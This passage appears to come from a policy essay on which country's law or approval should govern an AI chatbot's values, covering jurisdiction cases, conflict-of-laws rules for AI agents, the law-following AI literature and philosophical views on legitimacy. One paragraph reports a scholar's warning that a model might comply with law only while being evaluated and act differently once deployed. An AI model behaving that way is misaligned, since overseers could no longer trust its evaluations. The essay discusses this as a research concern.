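This differs from the Brussels effect because a company that builds on a Chinese model may take on its restrictions without knowing it, even though it has no duty to keep them. A Californian company that adopts an EU standard knows it is doing so and can stop. Foreign users also get only some of the restrictions the Chinese state requires at home, since the Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused far fewer political requests about a foreign democracy than about China.

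Bradford noted in 2021 that Beijing had exported its standards by building infrastructure abroad, which she considered a different approach from the EU's. Releasing free models that foreign companies build on is closer to that approach than to market regulation. China is also seeking influence over formal standards. Its July 2025 action plan on global AI governance proposes a leading role for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, according to Mok. Standards agreed there could spread Chinese ideas about testing and safety even if no other government adopted China's list of forbidden subjects.

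### American requirements and procurement

The 2022 forecast dismissed a "Washington effect" because the United States seemed unlikely to regulate more strictly than the EU. It did not predict that Washington would make political neutrality a condition of federal purchases. The documents that agencies ask for could spread easily, because a developer that has written a model summary for one customer can give it to others with almost no extra work.

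A developer can easily meet the neutrality condition for government agencies alone by selling them a version with a separate system prompt and leaving the public chatbot unchanged. But if the public model is already close to what agencies accept, adjusting it slightly for everyone may be cheaper than offering a second product. There is little evidence so far on which approach developers have taken, and it would be hard to collect because a company may also change its model's politics for commercial reasons at the same time.

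American values spread more simply, because American companies supply many of the world's chatbots. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposes to extend this by exporting the country's "full AI technology stack" (quoted in Mok) to states willing to join an American alliance. The plan also calls for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk framework. Siegmann and Anderljung had named NIST among the bodies whose standards might spread globally. If the references are removed, a company in Singapore that uses the framework as a checklist could stop testing for misinformation without any government telling it to.

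## Which government's approval prevails in law

Companies often apply one government's rules in other countries because it saves them money. If a company refuses to, someone has to enforce them, and no court has general authority to rank one state's approval of a model above another's. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and a company cannot bring a case there. A company also cannot use a Chinese filing as a defence in Italy, or an American federal contract as a defence in China. Which approval prevails therefore depends on whose rule applies to a particular use of the model and which government can enforce its rule against the company.

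International law treats the power to make laws and the power to enforce them separately. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave states wide freedom to apply their laws to events abroad. But it held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Thailand can declare that its law covers a chatbot's answer in Brisbane, but it cannot send police there to enforce that law without Australia's permission.

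### Grounds for claiming reach

The most widely accepted ground for jurisdiction is *territory*, which lets a state regulate what happens within its borders. A chatbot's answer can have several locations. A user may type the request in Brisbane, a data centre in Oregon may compute the answer, and staff in California may have written the policy behind it.

A state may also claim jurisdiction over conduct abroad that has *effects* at home. American courts developed this ground in competition law. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand applied American law to a cartel agreement that foreign companies had made abroad, because they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. The EU's AI Act similarly covers systems whose output people use in the EU. This basis for jurisdiction is broad, since a popular chatbot has some effect almost everywhere.

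*Nationality* lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The United States could in principle regulate OpenAI's answers to users in Kenya, and China could do the same with DeepSeek's.

Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreigners abroad who threaten the state itself. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or a regent with three to fifteen years in prison. The code classes this as an offence against the security of the kingdom, and Section 7 lets Thai courts punish such offences wherever they occur.

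### Doctrines that limit those claims

*Comity* is the respect that courts show for other states' authority when no treaty requires it, and it often affects how judges read statutes. Vázquez (2019), in *Choice of Law as Geographic Scope Limitation*, describes the American version. Congress usually writes laws in general terms, and the Supreme Court once observed that a literal reading of one such law would cover a sailor on a Chinese junk who had never left Chinese waters. American courts therefore presume that a federal statute concerns domestic matters unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. This presumption helps to avoid accidental clashes with other countries' laws.

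Comity does not give any state's law priority either. Vázquez argues that if a state limits its own law out of deference to other states, they need not treat that limit as binding. Suppose Colorado confined its AI law to decisions made in Colorado out of deference to Wyoming. A Wyoming court that had its own reasons to use Colorado's law could still apply it to a decision made in Wyoming. Each state decides how far to defer, so two states may both defer or both refuse.

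*Foreign compulsion* is the defence that another state's law required the conduct at issue. Chinese makers of vitamin C relied on it when American buyers sued them for fixing export prices. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that American judges should respectfully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it as conclusive. In 2021 an appeals court concluded that Chinese law had required the price-fixing and dismissed the case on comity grounds.

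The defence is narrow because the foreign law must require the conduct, not just permit or encourage it. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court applied American competition law to London reinsurers because they could have obeyed both American and British law, a test close to requiring a strict conflict between the two. A Chinese company whose chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown with users in Chicago would have trouble meeting this test, since China's filing rules cover services offered to the public in China.

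The third restraint is the *refusal to enforce foreign judgments*. Someone who wins a case in Paris and wants to collect the money in California has to ask a Californian court. American courts do not enforce foreign fines, as the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (2006) explains. They may enforce other foreign judgments, even ones based on very different law, unless the result would be "repugnant" to public policy. Since 2010 the federal SPEECH Act has also barred them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for speech.

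Australian courts have a comparable rule. In 1988 the High Court of Australia refused to stop the publication of *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir, because the British government was asking it to protect British governmental interests. The same rule would apply if Thailand asked an Australian court to punish an insult to its king.

### Four disputes over online content

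#### Yahoo and Nazi memorabilia

In April 2000 two French groups, an anti-racism league and a union of Jewish students, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see auctions of Nazi objects on its American website. Yahoo's French site followed French law, but the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions on the American site inaccessible from France.

Yahoo replied that it had no technical means of complying fully. Three experts told the court that the company could identify about 70% of users in France from their internet connections, and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two of them thought that asking users for their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90% for the auctions. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day.

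Yahoo sued the two groups in California instead of appealing in France. A federal judge there ruled in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme* (N.D. Cal. 2001) that the First Amendment prevented American courts from enforcing the orders. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Yahoo's suit in 2006 without deciding the free-speech question. Three of its eleven judges thought the lower court had no authority over the French groups, and three more thought the dispute was premature.

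By then Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, though it said the French orders were not the reason. The French court had imposed no penalty, and the two groups did not intend to seek one if Yahoo kept to its new policy. American users lost access to most of these auctions even though French law never prevailed in California.

#### Google and the French privacy regulator

EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. Google removed such links from its European sites, and later also hid them from searchers in the country of the person who complained. CNIL, France's privacy regulator, wanted them removed worldwide, and fined Google €100,000 in 2016.

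In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that when EU law requires a search engine to remove links, it must do so throughout the EU but not beyond it. Google had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links, or at least seriously discourage them. The court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court annulled the French regulator's fine against Google in 2020.

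#### Google and Equustek

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a former distributor of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. The distributor ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google agreed to remove hundreds of the distributor's pages from its Canadian search results, but the distributor moved the material to new pages, and most of its buyers were outside Canada. A Canadian court then ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide.

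In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order 7–2. The majority said Google could return to the Canadian courts if it could show that the order made it break another country's law. Google instead went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. The court relied on Section 230, which protects online services from liability for material that others provide.

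When Google took that ruling back to British Columbia in 2018, the court there declined to change its order. American law allowed Google to list the websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey both countries' laws by leaving the websites out.

#### Australia and X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a service in a Sydney church, and a video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to take all reasonable steps to remove the video from 65 URLs on its platform. X blocked those URLs for users with Australian IP addresses. The Commissioner objected that many Australians use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country, and asked a court to make X hide the posts from everyone.

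In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the Commissioner that the statute protects everyone physically in Australia, including VPN users. Neither side disputed that only a worldwide block would protect them all. But he held that a worldwide block was not a "reasonable" step to require, because it would let an Australian official decide what people with no connection to Australia could see. Comity would ordinarily leave that decision to their own governments. Experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce such an order.

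The judge let the temporary injunction lapse, and the Commissioner dropped the case the following month. The judge's decision was an early ruling in an urgent case, so it did not settle the point permanently.

| Dispute | Users covered by the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Those in France | Orders stood in France, and no American court enforced them |
| *Google v CNIL* | Everyone | EU law required removal only within the EU |
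| *Google v Equustek* | Everyone | Order stood in Canada, and an American court blocked its enforcement in the United States |
| *eSafety Commissioner v X* | Everyone, because of VPNs | Court refused to extend the injunction, so the block covered only Australian addresses |

### Territorial and worldwide orders

The main legal difference between these cases is whether an order protects users in the country that issued it or controls what everyone sees. Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, calls this "scope of jurisdiction", meaning how far geographically a decision should apply. Even a court with clear authority over a company must still decide whether its order should apply outside the country.

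An order limited to one country never blocks all access there. In the Yahoo case, experts could promise the French court that filtering would be no more than 90% effective. In the X case, Australians with a VPN could still watch the stabbing video that X had blocked in Australia. Courts have mostly tolerated such gaps.

Worldwide orders are harder to get around than national ones but cause more conflict. In the Yahoo case, a coalition of media organisations warned that if courts enforced foreign orders, companies would have to limit speech to the "lowest common denominator" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court throws out Yahoo case over French web restrictions* (2006)). In the notation used earlier, the company could then show users everywhere only the responses that belong to every Aᵢ(x), even where only one state had a real interest in the answer. The warning fits the orders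 that CNIL and the eSafety Commissioner wanted, but it doesn't fit the French orders against Yahoo very well, since they covered only users in France.

The eSafety Commissioner pointed out in *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing* that X removes posts worldwide whenever its own policies call for it, and objects only when Australian law requires worldwide removal. The judge agreed that X could easily have justified removing the video everywhere. But a company's freedom to adopt a worldwide policy does not give a government the power to impose one.

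The subject of the order matters too. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a worldwide order partly because few countries protect the sale of goods made with stolen trade secrets, and the majority did not think the order suppressed speech that deserved protection. Governments disagree far more about kings, massacres and disputed islands, so a worldwide order about a chatbot's political answers would resemble CNIL's demand much more than Equustek's.

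### When a model generates the content

All four disputes concerned material that already existed at known addresses. The Australian notice listed 65 addresses, and anyone could check whether X had blocked each one. A chatbot writes a new answer to each request, so a court could not list the answers to block. It would have to describe a kind of answer and order the company to prevent it, but neither filters nor training can do that reliably. The court would also have to decide how many failures amount to disobedience.

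In other ways, territorial orders suit generated content better than social media posts. People everywhere see the same post on X, whereas a chatbot usually writes for one person whose approximate location the company knows. The chatbot can give a user in Bangkok a different answer without affecting a user in Brisbane. VPNs would still let users get around some of these controls, and a developer that obeyed a Thai order by changing the model weights it uses in every country would also restrict Australians.

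The company may also lose some of its legal protection. Google won in California because Section 230 covers material that others provide, but a chatbot's developer helps to create the answer, so the statute may not apply. The First Amendment may also protect the company less. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit alleging that a chatbot caused a teenager's suicide, a federal court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that the court took seriously the idea that protected speech must come from a person's choice to express something. If other courts agree, foreign orders against chatbots would meet less resistance in the United States than the French orders against Yahoo did, although American courts would still not collect a foreign fine.

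### AI systems that have to choose a law

In these disputes, judges and company lawyers worked out which law applied. An AI agent that books travel, signs contracts or publishes documents in several countries may have to do so itself, many times a day. Kolt and colleagues suggest borrowing from *conflict of laws*, the rules that courts use when a case has links to more than one place. They say an AI system might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, or where the people affected by its actions are.

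Suppose a user in Brisbane asks a chatbot for a flyer criticising Thailand's king, to hand out at a local rally. The chatbot's developer is in California and runs the service itself on servers in Oregon.

| Whose location decides | Place | Is the flyer lawful there? |
|---|---|---|
| The system in operation | Brisbane if that means where the user reads the answer, Oregon if it means where the software runs | Yes |
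| Servers | Oregon | Yes |
| Developer | California | Yes |
| Deployer | California, or Australia if a local firm had built the app | Yes |
| User | Brisbane | Yes |
| People affected | Brisbane for those at the rally, Thailand for the king | Yes in Brisbane; in Thailand it could be a crime |

Thai law applies under only one row, and only if the king counts as an affected person and his location outweighs everyone else's. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thai law when it refused such a request from an Australian address, although Thai law applies under almost none of these candidates.

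The candidate rules agree here because the case is easy, but each can give a bad result in other cases. Under the server rule, the flyer could be a crime whenever the company's other servers were busy and it sent the user's request to a data centre in Bangkok. The developer rule would apply American law to most of the world's chatbot users. The user's location gives the most natural result for a private conversation, but not when an agent acts in another country. If the user told an agent to send the flyer to a print shop in Bangkok, the printer could go to prison, and an agent that considered only Australian law would miss that risk.

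Under conflict-of-laws rules, courts routinely apply foreign law to contracts and injuries, but they do not apply foreign criminal law. An Australian judge might decide a dispute over a Thai hotel booking under Thai law but would never convict someone under Section 112. A model that refuses the flyer because of Section 112 therefore gives Thai criminal law an effect in Australia that no Australian court would give it. The refusal also omits the presumption, applied by American judges, that a statute's general words do not cover conduct abroad. Thailand's Section 7 states that the offence extends abroad, which would rebut the presumption in a Thai court, but other countries are not obliged to accept that claim.

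Someone also has to choose the rule, and Kolt and colleagues list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. User agreements can specify which law governs some private disputes, but a user cannot agree to be exempt from a country's criminal law. The developer could then write the chosen rule into the system prompt, have the system look up current laws in a database, and use location data to tell where people are. The developer would still need to test whether the system identifies the right country, which is a different skill from knowing that country's law.

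### What the law-following AI literature says

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would do those people too much harm. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where an official who wanted to abuse power might otherwise use obedient AI to carry out orders.

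They say little about foreign law. Like Kolt and colleagues, they prefer law to values that a company picks because they think elected legislatures, constitutional checks and independent courts make law legitimate. This supports having an American agent follow American law, but it doesn't explain why the agent should follow the law of a country where nobody may freely criticise the ruler. In their research agenda, they ask which laws an agent should follow, and give the core of criminal and constitutional law priority over minor rules. None of the agenda's ten questions covers what the agent should do when two countries' laws conflict.

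They suggest that an agent unsure of the law might predict how a court would rule, much as American federal judges predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. The gap matters here because the agent would first have to know which court's ruling to predict. For the flyer, a Thai court might well convict and an Australian court would not. Federal judges avoid this problem because other rules already determine which state's law they use.

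Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that treating law as a stable stand-in for a society's values ignores conflicts between legal systems. She adds that an agent that follows the spirit of a law has to judge the law's purpose, which brings back the disputes over values that the proposal was meant to avoid. She also warns that an agent may comply only while it is being tested. For example, a model that cites Thai law in an evaluation might apply it differently once deployed.

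Obeying a law exactly can be a mistake. Participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI discussed research on what would happen if automated monitoring replaced selective enforcement of the EU's privacy law. Rules that officials seldom enforce could then have serious effects that legislators never intended. Thailand prosecutes very few people under Section 112 for remarks made abroad, so a chatbot that refused all requests for such remarks worldwide would enforce the law far more thoroughly than the Thai police do.

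#### Unjust laws

Kolt and colleagues state that a properly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find less extreme cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through elections. An AI system that chose which laws to obey would have great discretion, which could undermine the principle that law applies equally to everyone.

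International human rights law could serve as a standard when a national law violates rights. It gives fairly clear guidance on the flyer. Thailand and Australia are both parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the committee that monitors it expressed concern in 2011 about laws against insulting monarchs.

Human rights law would not have settled the Yahoo dispute. A treaty that both France and the United States accepted lets states restrict some speech to protect the rights of others, and France could defend its ban on selling Nazi objects on that basis. The United States accepted the treaty with a reservation that protects its broader view of free speech. An agent that consulted the treaty would learn that the French ban was probably permissible, but not whether an American website had to follow it.

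### What decides in practice

A government can usually enforce its rule if the company has something to lose in its territory, such as customers, money or employees. The dispute between Brazil and X in 2024 involved all of these. Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to suspend accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation. X refused, and closed its Brazilian office after he threatened to have its legal representative arrested. He then ordered internet providers to block the platform, and had about 18 million reais (3.3 million dollars) taken from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, another business that Elon Musk controls. After a few weeks, X suspended the accounts, appointed a new representative and paid its fines, and Brazilians could use the platform again in October.

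Threats against employees can work faster than fines. In September 2021 Russian officials threatened to prosecute local staff of Apple and Google if the companies kept offering an app that recommended opposition candidates. Both companies removed it in Russia on the day voting began. A company without an office in the country avoids this risk, which is partly why some governments require foreign services to appoint a local representative.

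Governments have a harder time enforcing orders against a company with few local assets. DeepSeek's website stayed available in Italy despite the privacy regulator's order, and the company may have cooperated with the competition authority later only because it wanted to keep its European users. A developer that publishes open weights and has no business in a country risks even less, and blocking its website doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

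X's record in Australia suggests that more modest demands, which don't change what people in other countries can see, are easier to enforce. X defeated the demand for a worldwide block, but it lost its appeal over a notice that required it to explain what Twitter had done about child abuse material (eSafety Commissioner's *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal*).

The company's home government can also make it riskier to obey a foreign one, as the FTC tried to do by warning about applying foreign speech rules to Americans. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches of the Digital Services Act that included misleading verification badges. Later that month the State Department barred a former EU commissioner and four campaigners from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor.

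Thailand has used market access to protect its king's reputation. It blocked YouTube for several months in 2007 over videos that mocked him, and restored access after the company agreed to hide such videos from users in Thailand. Google could presumably settle a dispute over Gemini in the same way, by restricting its answers in Thailand but not in Australia.

The user in Brisbane has less protection than Google if she travels. In 2011 Thai police arrested Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, while he was visiting Thailand. He had posted translated passages from a banned biography of the king while living in Colorado. A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, and the king pardoned him in 2012.

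## Which government's approval ought to prevail

Thai police could arrest Joe Gordon because he travelled to Thailand. That explains why Thai law prevailed, but it doesn't show that Thai law should have governed what he posted in Colorado. Political philosophers have long argued over when one society should accept another's rules, and their work suggests five answers to the question of whose approval of an AI model's values should prevail. A government's approval might deserve priority because the government rules the place where people use the model, because the approval respects human rights, or because voters can remove the officials who gave it. The decision might instead belong to everyone the model affects, or to the person using it.

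Two cases help compare these answers. In the first, the United Arab Emirates wants a version of ChatGPT for its officials that follows the monarchy's political line.

In the second case, a developer sells American federal agencies and European employers a system that ranks job applicants. The executive order behind the American neutrality rules gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. European equality law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, in which an apparently neutral test puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Suppose the developer finds that its system ranks women below equally qualified men, and trains it to stop. A European employer may need that correction to comply with the law, but an American agency might regard it as an ideological judgment that the developer built in on purpose.

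### Each people governs itself

The argument from sovereignty has three premises:

1. A people may govern itself by its own values.
2. Its state speaks for it.
3. What a model does inside the country is a domestic matter.

If all three hold, each government's approval prevails at home and nowhere else.

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known modern defence of the first premise in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which sets out eight principles for relations between peoples, including respect for one another's independence and a duty not to intervene. He wanted liberal peoples to accept "decent" non-liberal ones, which are peaceful, protect basic human rights and consult their members, even if they favour one religion or hold no competitive elections. He argued that refusing them respect would need strong reasons and would breed resentment. He also expected a decent society to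 reform sooner if others treated it as an equal.

Gabriel (2020) suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that an AI system could follow the principles of justice that the society around it endorses, so that people live with values they have accepted themselves. But Gabriel denied that whoever happens to govern a territory may decide how AI is used there. Rawls similarly wrote that a people's right to self-determination is "no shield" from condemnation when its institutions violate human rights.

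#### Does the state speak for its people?

A government might speak for its people because they share its values, or because they chose it and can remove it. Surveys give mixed evidence on whether people share their government's values.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the World Values Survey to measure how much people's answers shift when one characteristic changes. On a scale where 0 means identical patterns of answers, changing the country shifted them by 0.478 on average, compared with 0.288 for education and 0.214 for gender. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which examined support for military AI in nine countries, found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation. This means that two people from different countries disagree about military AI only slightly more, on average, than two from the same country.

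These results are compatible. Country can separate people better than any other single characteristic and still leave most of their disagreements unexplained.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a study of Europe by Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), compared ten language models' answers to survey questions with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. It scored how closely each model's answers matched each person's. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. That was at least as much as 15 social characteristics together, including income, education and religion. Country and all 15 characteristics combined still left more than half of the variation unexplained.

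The scores measure agreement with a model, so they are only indirect evidence of what people value, but they are still useful for judging national editions. Bulgarians agreed with the models least and Swedes most, so an edition adapted to Bulgaria might suit many Bulgarians better. But Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group in the study, and an edition that followed the average Bulgarian might not suit Bulgaria's Muslim minority any better than the original. The results also depend on which questions are asked. Country explained much less of the variation in scores for most of the models on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as whether a person resembles someone who values tradition.

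A parliament can speak for a country whose citizens disagree, because those who lose one vote can try to win the next. But disagreement undermines the claim that a government's approval expresses values the whole nation shares. An autocracy therefore has trouble showing that its approval represents the country on either ground, since its people can't replace it and don't all share its values.

Rawls offered autocracies a narrower way to qualify, as what he called decent societies. In a decent society, representative bodies look after each group's interests, officials must answer objections on their merits, and people may dissent, so a state that jails its critics does not qualify.

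#### Is a model's conduct at home a domestic matter?

The third premise fails when restrictions stay in weights that people use abroad, as they do in some Chinese models. In an earlier essay, Rawls (1993) required a non-liberal society that seeks wider influence to respect the independence of other societies and "the liberties within" them. A government that makes developers train its restrictions into shared weights may unintentionally violate this requirement.

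A defender of sovereignty can reply that governments should then confine their rules to local filters and instructions. This reply preserves the third premise but gives sovereign states, including democracies, a duty that few have accepted. Gabriel doubted in 2020 that anyone could divide advanced AI neatly by country, and compared it to the internet, whose basic design crosses borders despite local controls. Regional variants have since shown that companies can vary much of a chatbot's behaviour by region, so his doubt now applies mainly to what is in the weights.

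### A minimum of human rights

On the second view, people have certain rights whatever their government decides, and a company facing two conflicting approvals should follow the one that respects those rights. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. The Oversight Board points out that the UN committee that interprets this treaty considers laws penalising criticism of a government to be incompatible with the covenant.

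The covenant binds states, while the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover companies. Under Principle 23, a company whose legal duties conflict with human rights should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights". Under Principle 19, companies are also responsible for addressing harms linked to them through a business relationship. OpenAI could therefore have some responsibility for what a government does with an edition obtained through G42.

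Principle 23 also expects companies to obey the law wherever they operate, so it doesn't simply rank human rights above national law. The company should look among the responses the state permits, Aᵢ(x), for the one that restricts the user's rights least. If Emirati law prohibits a criticism of the ruling family, the company could omit the criticism and tell the user it has done so, instead of presenting the official position as fact. If every permitted response would involve the company in a grave abuse, it may have to withdraw.

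Human rights are attractive mainly because people can accept them for different reasons. Gabriel, borrowing a term from Rawls, calls this an *overlapping consensus*. One person may oppose torture because life is sacred, and another because a ban makes everybody safer. Scholars have found support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, adopt a similar order for AI agents, in which universal values limit national and industry values, which in turn limit those of a particular organisation.

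#### How much the minimum should include

People who agree on human rights in general often disagree about their content. Article 19 allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals. A monarchy could argue that insults to the ruler endanger public order. Gabriel describes a review of 84 ethical codes for AI. The codes converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed over what these meant and whom they covered. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) likewise finds that governments broadly share such values but apply them in very different ways.

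Rawls's list of rights is shorter than the covenant's. It includes subsistence, security, freedom from slavery, personal property and similar treatment of similar cases. In the 1993 essay, he accepted a society without free speech in the liberal sense, provided that people could express dissent through the groups they belonged to. His list might allow a chatbot that declined to mock the king, but the covenant, as its committee interprets it, would not allow a law that forced the chatbot to decline. The philosopher Audard describes some critics who think Rawls tolerated too many limits on human rights and others who think even his version is too Western to apply everywhere.

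Gabriel also points out that rights against violence have nearly universal support but give little guidance on ordinary questions. Rights to goods such as health care would give a model more guidance but have less support. Neither kind of right determines how a chatbot should describe a disputed island.

#### Who applies it

No court hears complaints under the Guiding Principles, so each company judges its own compliance. OpenAI would decide whether it had done enough to protect Emirati users while the UAE was both its customer and a source of investment. The Oversight Board found it unclear which principles AI companies use when national law and human rights diverge.

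Defenders can reply that hard cases don't make the easy ones uncertain. The committee has given a clear answer on criticism of rulers, and a company that published its policy in advance would find it harder to make an exception for a valuable customer. I find this persuasive for the Thai flyer, but the approach helps less when both sides can appeal to equality, as in the hiring case.

### Governments that answer to voters

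The third view gives more weight to an approval from a government that its people can remove. *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (Buchanan 2002) supplies the main premises. A government wields political power when it tries to be the only maker and enforcer of rules in its territory, and it is legitimate if it is morally justified in doing so. Buchanan argues that where institutions could give people a democratic say over who holds that power, only a democratic government is legitimate. Governments exercise political power when they license or ban a chatbot, so on this view an approval from a government that could hold free elections but refuses to would carry no moral weight of its own.

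The usual reason for the second premise is equality. If nobody is born with a right to rule, the few who make rules for everyone else need some authorisation from them. Gabriel adds that a vote can show that people have endorsed a principle, which a good argument for it cannot.

On this view, companies can still have moral reasons to follow an autocracy's rules. Buchanan separates a government's legitimacy from people's reasons to comply, because a law against killing is worth obeying whoever issued it. Similarly, a developer should keep child abuse material off its service in any country. But if the only reason for a rule is that the ruler wants it, such as a rule requiring an AI system to express a certain opinion of the ruling family, the developer has no moral reason to follow it beyond the consequences of refusing.

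Some accounts of legitimacy do not require democracy. Peter, in *The Human Right to Political Participation*, argues that legitimacy requires a right to take part in politics, which need not be a right to democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, some philosophers define legitimacy as minimal justice, which would be close to the human-rights view.

The obvious objection is that democracies disagree with one another. Americans and Europeans both elect the people who make their rules, and Buchanan's test doesn't rank one electorate above the other. An American election also doesn't authorise anyone to make rules for Lyon. Democratic standing is therefore more useful for discounting some approvals than for choosing between the rest. If two democracies conflict, the natural next step is to let each decide for its own territory, which is the first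 view with a stricter second premise.

Someone also has to judge which governments qualify. The Oversight Board used Freedom House's ratings to choose countries for its tests, but a company that used them to decide whose laws to respect would give Freedom House a great deal of power. The process behind an approval can matter as much as the type of government. The European Parliament voted on the AI Act, but Congress did not vote on the American neutrality memorandum.

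*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes more detailed criteria: rules for AI should come from institutions that people already recognise, be justified with reasons people can understand, and be open to challenge before an impartial reviewer. It argues that no single design will achieve this everywhere, because legitimacy arises within particular political communities. By these criteria, a democracy that approved a chatbot through secret tests with no appeal would lose some of its advantage.

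### Everyone the model affects

Theories of democracy usually start with the citizens of a state. In their introduction to a book on the *all-affected principle*, Fung and Gray start instead with the people whose interests a decision affects, including those who live elsewhere and have no way to influence it. The Australian user who couldn't get a flyer about the Thai king is one such person. On this view, neither Thailand nor Australia could properly approve a worldwide model alone, because each would leave out people the model affects.

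Deciding whom to include is difficult because the people affected depend on which option wins, and nobody knows that before the vote. The options also depend on who drew up the ballot. The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded that the only safe electorate is everyone any outcome might affect, which for most decisions is close to everyone in the world. His *Democratically Binding* also examines how the principle of including everyone affected bears on the right to vote and on whether laws bind people.

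*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but argues that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries around groups of voters. It adds that if a person's say depends on their interests, it is not obvious why everyone should have an equal say.

*Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* describes a version of the all-affected principle in which people have influence in proportion to their stakes. Under that version, residents of the UAE would have more influence than Canadians over a decision about the AI system's Emirati edition.

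Numbers can still overwhelm stakes. Suppose a country has 10 million residents, each with a stake of 1, and each of the other 8 billion people in the world has a stake of s. Outsiders have more total influence as soon as

8,000,000,000 × s > 10,000,000

which means s > 0.00125. A stake one eight-hundredth the size of a resident's would be enough. Counting only significant stakes would avoid this result, but then someone has to decide what is significant, and the governments in dispute are unlikely to agree.

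Another reply replaces the vote with Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. They would also have reason to reject worldwide bans on criticising a particular ruler, since each might turn out to be a dissident or a user in Brisbane with no connection to that ruler. The method helps much less with a disputed island, because people who don't know which side they are on have no reason to prefer either side's description of it.

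The principle is easier to defend as a duty to listen to users abroad. A regulator could invite their comments before approving a test that developers will probably satisfy by changing shared weights. These users would not get a veto, but officials would at least know about the burdens they were imposing.

### The person using the model

The fifth view leaves the decision to the user. It draws on John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, which Gabriel also discusses: people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Most conversations with a chatbot mainly affect the person who started them. If users can choose the model's outlook, two neighbours who disagree about a president can each have a chatbot that suits them, without a government choosing between them.

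Existing rules partly allow this. The American neutrality principle allows partisan content when a user asks for it, and users can override many of the defaults in OpenAI's specification. The view also fits the finding that people differ greatly within each country.

Some evidence suggests that developers could adapt models to individual preferences. In *DiverValue-Bench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions and answers from the stated preferences of 1,396 people from 74 countries or regions. After they trained two families of open models on it, the models' answers matched those preferences between 78% and 89% of the time, up from about 27%. However, the seven kinds of preference included creativity, fluency and factual accuracy, and a model that can learn how creative a user wants it to be may still handle that user's politics badly.

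The case for user choice is considerably weaker when other people can be harmed. A person who asks for a sexual image of a colleague has consented to the result, but the colleague hasn't. In the hiring case, the employer is the user, while the applicants bear the consequences. User choice therefore suits private conversations much better than systems that make decisions about other people.

Children are a separate problem because they may not be able to judge their own interests. Many pupils would choose a tutor that writes their essays, and Estonia had good reason to offer them one that doesn't. A defender of user choice can let parents or schools decide until children are old enough. But governments disagree about when that is, and a state school that chooses for its pupils is a government body. The defender therefore needs some other authority to decide who counts as an adult and what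 counts as harm.

### The five views applied to the two cases

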